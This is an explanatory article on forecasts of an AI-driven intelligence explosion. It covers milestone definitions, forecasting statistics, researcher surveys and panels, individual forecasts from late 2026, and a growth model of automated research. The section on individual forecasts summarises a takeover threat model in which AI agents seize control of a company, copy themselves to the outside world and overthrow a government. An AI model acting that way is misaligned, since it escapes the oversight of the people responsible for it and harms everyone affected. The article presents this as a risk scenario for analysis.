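# Intelligence-explosion timelines in the AI safety community and how they shape research priorities

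## What an intelligence explosion is and what a timeline measures

An intelligence explosion is a sharp, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. The idea rests on a feedback loop. AI systems are taking over more and more of the skilled intellectual work of building AI, and a system that does this work well can help build a successor that does it better. Researchers disagree about whether the loop would keep speeding up or fade out, and about when it might start.

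Much of the argument takes place in the AI safety community, a loose and mixed group of researchers, laboratory safety teams, nonprofits, funders and forum writers who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. For example, the widely read scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, has five authors: a former OpenAI researcher, a forecaster with a top competition record, the founder of a policy group, a Harvard student, and a blogger who volunteered to make the writing engaging. In this community, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Someone with short timelines expects an intelligence explosion, or AI able to start one, within about five years.

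### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the crucial part implicit: the step can repeat, with each machine designing the next.

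Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that scores such predictions, lists the forecast as wrong. His argument did not depend on the date, and it survived the failed forecast.

Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each step would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who began writing about "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones) around 2001, spent years on those questions. In late 2008 he debated them at length with Robin Hanson, a sceptical economist, on their blog. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reframed the problem as one of returns on investment, namely whether an AI that puts its thinking into improving its own thinking gets back enough to keep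 going, or gets back less each round. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger readership and sorted possible explosions by how long they would last, from decades down to hours.

In most of this writing AI was hypothetical, and the picture was often of one program rewriting itself. The current version, described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), takes place inside the companies that build AI, where AI systems already write most of the code. Each new generation of systems does a larger share of the research, works faster, and helps produce the next generation. No system has to rewrite itself, and humans still do much of the work at the start. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, which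 shows that the idea has spread well beyond the forums where it developed.

Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of cases, including ones where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor and ones where the gains soon taper off. A company can therefore truthfully announce that its AI is helping to build the next AI even when there is no sign of an explosion.

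Definitions of the explosion also vary. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a 2023 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about a feedback loop that makes technological progress in general more than ten times faster in under five years. Chan and colleagues define the explosion by AI progress alone. They allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, so someone could expect an explosion by their definition but not by the survey's.

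### Software, chips and factories

The fastest feedback loop is in software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into capable AI. When researchers find a better training method, they can use it almost immediately, and the improved system can start on the next improvement right away. An explosion driven by this loop alone, without faster growth in computing hardware, is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. Most forecasts in the safety community are about this kind.

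AI can also help design better chips, and those chips can run more and better AI. This hardware loop is slower because, as Chan and colleagues note, new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A loop through the wider physical economy, in which AI-run factories build robots that build more factories, is slower still, at least at first. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland described the sequence in *AI 2027* as an intelligence explosion in 2027 followed by an "industrial explosion" of robots building robots in 2028.

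The slower loops matter most if the software loop stalls. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the automation of the wider economy. On the settings of Lifland, who works at the nonprofit, the model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised the figure by hand to 60%, largely to allow for these omissions.

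### Milestones on the way

An intelligence explosion has no obvious start date, so forecasters estimate when AI will have the abilities that would make one possible. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would rather give up.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers may still be very useful, and the company doesn't have to fire them for an AI to qualify. The project's model also requires the AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, to match the output of the human coders working without AI.

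Besides coding, research requires choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean, a skill known in the field as research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Forecasters expect AC first because code is easier to learn from. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) notes that examples of code are plentiful and that a program is easier to check than a research decision.

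Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research. For modelling purposes, the AI Futures Project counts a system as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), a later milestone, must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

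*AI 2027* offers one example of a path through these milestones, in the version of the story where companies keep racing:

| Milestone | What the AI can replace or surpass | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AC | A company's human coders | By March 2027 |
| SAR | Its human researchers | By August 2027 |
| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | By December 2027 |
| ASI | The best humans, by a wide margin, at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

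The word "by" is used because the scenario's milestones were older and stricter. For example, its superhuman coder had to work 30 times faster than the company's best programmer, with 30 copies running for every researcher at the company. The scenario had no separate entry for TED-AI, but a superintelligence would certainly qualify as TED-AI.

The path also illustrates what "years into months" would mean. Between August and November 2027, the scenario's AI goes from matching the best researchers to being vastly better than them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans working without AI, on the same hardware, would need about 19 years to make the same progress, with an 80% range from about two years to 380.

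### Date and speed

Takeoff is the period between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far surpasses them. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it begins. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast its length by assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, but even with the start date fixed, their 80% range ran from June 2027 to after 2100, or from three months to more than 70 years after the start.

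Even people who use the same model can expect different takeoff speeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland choose different settings for theirs, and the setting that matters most for takeoff is how quickly AI gains research taste. The AI Futures Project reports that changing only this setting in Kokotajlo's version, to Lifland's lower value, lengthens the time between AC and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

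In practice, forecasts of an early date and a fast takeoff tend to go together. In the AI Futures Project's model, if automation speeds up research a great deal, the milestones come sooner and the gaps between them shrink. Kokotajlo was not sure that the model is right about this, because if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have much more computing power by then, and the takeoff might be even faster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought a runaway loop was possible but a slow ramp-up more likely, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. His view is about speed, so someone could share it and still expect the ramp-up to begin next month.

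The distinction matters in practice because a late explosion that takes weeks might leave less time to react than an early one that takes years.

### The most likely year and the median

A timeline is a spread of probabilities, but people usually quote it as a single year, and there is more than one way to pick that year. Take an invented forecaster who thinks a milestone could arrive in any of five years:

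| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 20% | 65% |
| 2035 | 20% | 85% |
| 2060 | 15% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2034. All three describe the same opinion. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster puts the odds against the milestone arriving that year at three to one.

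The three figures come apart because the distribution is lopsided. AI cannot arrive in the past, but it can be late by decades, if chips run short or some ingredient turns out to be missing. Move the last 15% from 2060 to 2100 and the mean jumps to about 2040, while the mode and the median stay where they were. Give any probability at all to "never" and the mean ceases to exist. This is a good reason for forecasters to quote medians. Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the invented one: in December 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on AC by mid-2027 and 50% by mid-2032, but reached 90% only in 2085. (Lifland has shortened that forecast a good deal since.)

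According to a note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added in November 2025, the year in the title of *AI 2027* was their mode, or most likely year, at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when the writing began, but it had moved to 2028 by April 2025. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the whole story by a year would have been a lot of work.

This choice later led the *Guardian* and several other papers to compare the median from the team's new model with the old most likely year and report a delay. The AI Futures Project objected to the comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The same comparison would show a three-year delay for the invented forecaster, from 2027 to 2030, even though that forecaster's opinion had not changed. Some of the reported delay was real, since Kokotajlo's median had moved to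 the end of 2030 by then, but the headlines exaggerated it.

### A date for what?

Even two medians may not be comparable, because people mean different events when they talk about timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six: the development of a system with a particular capability, some effect on the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome), the moment when AI has taken over AI research, the moment when AI is visibly in charge, and the moment when everyone is dead.

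The events that a timeline might date can lie years apart within a single scenario. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, superintelligence exists by the end of 2027, robots transform industry in 2028, and by 2030 AI systems run everything and kill nearly all humans. Any of those years could fairly be called the scenario's date, depending on which event is meant.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of all human occupations. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the medians are 69 years apart. Careful forecasters also mix their targets. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the *point of no return* would come by 2030, and in 2023 Kokotajlo estimated when AI could do 99% of remote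 jobs. The AI Futures Project later plotted both forecasts on one graph as medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes that prediction precise enough to be proved right or wrong, then gives the more precise version about a 6% chance of coming true.

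The point of no return is probably the most important date for someone deciding what to work on, because work that produces results after it comes too late. It is also much harder to forecast than the other milestones. Benchmarks can track how well AI writes code, but none measures whether human decisions still matter, so most published timelines give dates for capabilities.

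## Who in the safety community expects it, and how soon

The safety community has no membership list, so researchers can't survey a random sample of it about when an intelligence explosion will come. They have instead interviewed and polled overlapping groups, such as AI researchers and experienced forecasters, and some of the community's best-known members have published their own forecasts. By November 2026, several of those members gave a substantial probability to an explosion within a few years, but it is much harder to establish how many others in the community agree.

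### Interviews with AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier company (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The questions covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold it back, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do.

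Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to it, in which AI becomes very good at coding, takes over more of the research around the code, and eventually runs whole projects alone. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. However, 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of computing power. At least 11 must therefore have both named this risk and raised doubts about explosive growth.

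Among respondents, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

The participants had their own explanations for this split. Some at the companies said that they had watched AI improve for years and seen earlier objections fail, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. By contrast, one participant said that people who raise the subject in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

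Another explanation is that believers choose to work at AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them. To the extent that this is true, the confidence inside the companies partly reflects whom they hire, and outsiders shouldn't treat all of it as evidence. But company staff also see systems that outsiders cannot. This advantage may grow, because many of the participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves.

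The sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who think the subject is silly probably won't spend an hour discussing it. We therefore can't infer from 20 out of 25 participants that 80% of AI researchers hold the view, and Field and colleagues do not claim that we can.

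The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers for some of the results. The paper's summary reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep their research systems internal, but its results section gives the figure as half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. The participants also disagreed about timelines, so the study is better evidence that these researchers take an explosion seriously than that they expect one soon.

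### Forecasting panels

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR asked two small panels how likely certain outcomes were by a set date. One panel had eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The other had ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events but are not AI specialists.

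The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. METR defined this using "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold, because the old algorithms would have needed four times the original computing power to match the new model.

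The panels estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require three normal years of progress each year. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* a year, it would have to grow by *g*³ a year instead.

The median expert gave this speed-up a 20% chance of happening in time, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. It would be only a mild intelligence explosion, but both panels thought it unlikely.

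METR also asked how likely progress would be to triple before 2029 if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Even then, some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

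The two panels disagreed more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The panels were so small that replacing one or two people could noticeably change a median, and individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also warns that its experts do not represent AI experts in general, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science.

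Larger panels have also tended to expect later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate project by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Gizmodo reported that its members expected superintelligence to take much longer than the heads of AI companies were promising.

But the broad panels have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution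 to one such problem in September 2026.

Todd expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. As a member of the expert panel, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September.

Company leaders did best in this comparison. According to Todd, what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. That error is small for a product launch, but if longer forecasts slipped in the same proportion, something predicted in two years could take two to six.

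The panels' record is a good reason to distrust their later dates, but it does not confirm the earliest dates. Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about test results, revenue and the use of AI at work, rather than an intelligence explosion. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Individual forecasts in November 2026

The best-known forecasts of late 2026 are much more aggressive than those of the 2025 panels. They also refer to different events:

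| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, within a year | About 1 in 3, if developers do not slow down |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% |
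| Ege Erdil | The same event | About 20% |

Christiano's figure attracted the most attention, partly because of his career. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and previously led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had also just joined OpenAI's board when he gave the figure in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though he was speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026).

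In Christiano's scenario, automating AI development could produce a system that humans have little chance of controlling or competing with, even if it was trained entirely inside a data centre. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises what might come next. A swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government.

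Christiano thought this kind of outcome was much less likely than superintelligence itself. He put the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Even without any slowdown, he gave superintelligence within a year only a one-in-three chance.

Christiano had earlier thought a slow ramp-up more likely than a runaway loop. He seems to have changed his mind mostly about the date, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

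Mowshowitz forecasts an earlier milestone, SAR, but expects broader superintelligence to follow quickly. Mowshowitz writes that reaching the end of 2028 without something close to SAR, and without any effort to slow down, would be "surprising to me but not shocking".

Patel, a podcaster, also expects the automation of AI research to come first. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) estimates that AI is a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers.

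Kokotajlo and Erdil, an AI researcher with later timelines, can be compared more directly because they gave probabilities for the same event in a debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). A single headline date can leave out a lot. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also gave a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029.

### How opinion moved

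Short timelines were already common among industry leaders in early 2025. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Opinion then seemed to shift toward longer timelines. When the AI Futures Project revised its dates, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described Kokotajlo and his collaborators as "backpedaling", although some of the apparent retreat came from comparing a median with a most likely year.

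In the spring of 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel asked five of its forecasters when superintelligence would arrive, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, and the group's headline figure was the middle one, 2031. The spread within the individual forecasts was much wider. The forecaster with the earliest timeline gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by October 2027, while at least one gave at least a 10% chance that it would never arrive.

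By November, much earlier dates were in the news. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Patel's estimate had also changed. Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Two developments did much to cause the shift. One was the sudden success of AI in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of automation than mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why a result holds, whereas an AI company mostly needs to know that a new training method works. The other was METR's finding, published on 5 November, that progress at Anthropic on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of AI.

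A day later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Its subtitle gave the simplest extrapolation, that superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Several of the month's most prominent forecasts came out over the next two weeks.

These forecasts are not independent. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay on superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post. Häggström, who was already moving towards shorter timelines, wrote that Christiano's interview added "further fuel". Many of these people were also reacting to the same report about a single company. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among as many separate investigations would be, and a serious flaw in METR's findings would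 affect several of the forecasts.

Some people in the same discussion thought the shift had gone too far. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but became less comfortable with that endorsement after the AI Futures Project used the findings to support a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may soon be automated but doubt that this would quickly produce AI better than experts at everything else, and the METR report contains no evidence on that step.

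Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction, but that people who were surprised by METR's report should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He also worried that some were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

### From belief to plans

People can plan for an early explosion without expecting one. Erdil thinks an explosion before 2029 is unlikely and Kokotajlo thinks it is likely, but they agreed in their debate that the world needs a workable plan either way. For an event this large, a 20% chance is more than enough to justify preparation. Christiano, who put the chance at one in three, called it the "obvious top priority" to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away.

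There are also people who expect an explosion soon but carry on as before, so forecasts alone cannot show how much of the community is planning on short timelines. Organisations' policies and published advice are better evidence.

Anthropic's is the most specific. Its safety policy, as of the July 2026 version, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, Cotra explains, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of AI research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to, say, faster growth in computing power.

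In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the METR report as showing that it already had. Companies have legal reasons to list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the statement is limited evidence that Anthropic expected to meet the threshold soon. But the threshold had been in force for months by then, which shows that the company was preparing for automated research before the November forecasts. Meeting it would not by itself mean that an intelligence explosion had begun, since a doubling could level off.

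OpenAI is trying to automate research. Field and colleagues cite its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as naming the automation of scientific discovery among the company's main priorities, with a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. This is strong evidence that OpenAI takes the feedback loop seriously, but not that it has a safety plan. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular internal discussions about recursive self-improvement, though such discussions don't commit the companies to any action.

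Career advice has changed too. In March 2025 Todd wrote an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. It became part of the AI guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on choosing careers with a large social impact. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype, but he now thinks the article underestimated the rate of progress. Through the guide, people deciding whether to work on AI risk encountered the case for short timelines well before the METR report, though this doesn't show how many of them changed their plans.

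Governments have also begun to prepare, without settling on a date. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published on 30 November 2026, discusses what developers could do about automated AI research and what evidence would help governments track it. It treats the automation as already under way, but says it is uncertain how far and how fast it will go.

Leading companies are preparing for the automation of AI research, and some are pursuing it. Several of the safety community's most prominent figures also want society to prepare for an intelligence explosion that could come as early as 2027. This evidence does not establish that much of the community plans for an explosion within a few years. Neither interviews with AI researchers nor famous forecasts can show whether most people working on AI safety have reorganised their own work around such a date.

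By Mowshowitz's standard, a plan is bad if it needs more time than an intelligence explosion in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback should the explosion come later. He had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

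## How automated AI research could speed itself up

A plan for an intelligence explosion in 2027, or any other year, assumes that AI-run research can keep making itself faster. Economists have a model of when such a process accelerates and when it fades out. Most of the technical debate is about what number to put into that model and what the model leaves out.

### The loop

Suppose a company's AI can do everything its human researchers do. The AI researchers find a way to train or run models that takes half the computing power for the same work. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, or train more capable ones. This stronger workforce looks for the next improvement, and the process repeats.

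Even the first round of automation would greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens OpenAI's chips can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number an AI researcher would use in a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). The second number, about 500,000, comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models worked in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power as today's models and that OpenAI would leave no chips for customers.

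Other technologies have feedback loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better software for designing the next chips. But people still do much of the design work, so better software speeds up only part of it. AI could eventually do all the work of improving AI.

### When progress accelerates

The standard growth law comes from the economics of innovation. It connects the level of software, A, with the amount of research labour, E:

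dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to labour, or how much faster software improves when more researchers work on it. The exponent β (beta) measures rising difficulty, or how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g:

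g = E^λ / A^β

Adding labour raises the growth rate of software, but that rate falls as the software improves, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, the growth rate therefore falls over time.

Full automation changes the labour term. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to A. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives:

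g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, software keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, software still improves, but its growth rate falls.

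*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which makes r about 1.39. If software doubles in efficiency, twice as many AI researchers can run, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Further progress is also harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Overall, the growth rate rises by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

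The same numbers give a date. Let ε (epsilon) stand for λ − β, which is 0.39 here, and let g₀ be the growth rate on the day AI takes over all the research. Because g is proportional to A^ε and A grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate εg. The solution is:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − εg₀t)

Progress reaches ten times its starting pace when the denominator falls to 0.1, at t = 0.9/(εg₀). If software efficiency starts out tripling every year, g₀ is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and this takes about 2.1 years. Software would by then be about 370 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about ten times if it had kept tripling every year.

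After 2.3 years the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite growth rate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. The formula must stop describing reality before then, because of a physical limit or some other factor it leaves out.

Chan and colleagues use the same λ and β but calculate that the tenfold pace arrives after about 1.5 years. Most of the difference comes from the starting speed. They assume that software at first doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold growth a year. With that starting speed, the formula above gives 15 months. They get 17 because they add up the doublings one by one, where the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. In the formula, research speeds up continuously, so even the first doubling takes only 3.9 months.

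| Starting pace of software | How the speed-up enters | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling every year | Continuously | 25 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | Continuously | 15 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | After each doubling | 17 months |

The starting pace is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that software improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With ε still at 0.39, the pace would take 3.3 years to increase tenfold at the slow end of that interval and seven months at the fast end.

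All these dates assume that AI does all of the research and never runs short of computing power or data.

### Diminishing returns

In many fields, including agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, progress has become harder, and keeping it steady has taken more and more researchers. Adding researchers also helps less when they duplicate each other's work. The growth law already includes both effects, so whether they would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the value of r.

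The main estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The paper covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. An r of 1.5 would mean that doubling total research effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient.

These figures favour an explosion, but the 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, is entirely above 1.

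The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill had no count of the researchers in each field, so they counted published papers. This misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique that language models rely on and that owes much to work in computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

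The value of λ is also a reason for caution. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.64 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill accept that the data cannot reliably determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the date also depends on the difference, ε. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is reduced to 1, ε falls to 0.28 and progress takes 2.9 years to reach the tenfold pace instead of 2.1.

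Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not use papers. They combined the growth of OpenAI's staff with the growth of its computing budget, and compared the result with a software improvement of about threefold a year. This gave an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the same calculation gives 2.0, so changing the estimate of software progress alone can move r across the threshold.

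Another problem is that the true r may be lower. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power to match the LSTM's performance. In runs thirty times larger, it needed 26 times less.

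When the researchers extrapolated to the size of recent frontier models, the total gain since the LSTM exceeded 20,000-fold, and most of it came from two innovations. The extrapolation is large, spanning five orders of magnitude. But if it is roughly right, companies got much of their "software progress" by building larger models around a few old ideas, which automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't do.

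The value of r could also be higher, because the growth law treats better software as a larger workforce, when AI researchers would become smarter too. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little impact on the world. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If ability matters more than numbers, a growth model that mainly counts researchers underestimates the strength of the feedback loop.

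An r above 1 is therefore plausible but far from established. Applying the growth law to automated research is also an extrapolation, because economists built it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold within a year or two.

### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so millions of automated researchers would share the computing power that a few thousand people use for experiments today. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for the experiments they can't run.

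Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies raise their ratio of computing power to labour by about σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and researchers with few chips can compensate by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually spend most of their time waiting for results.

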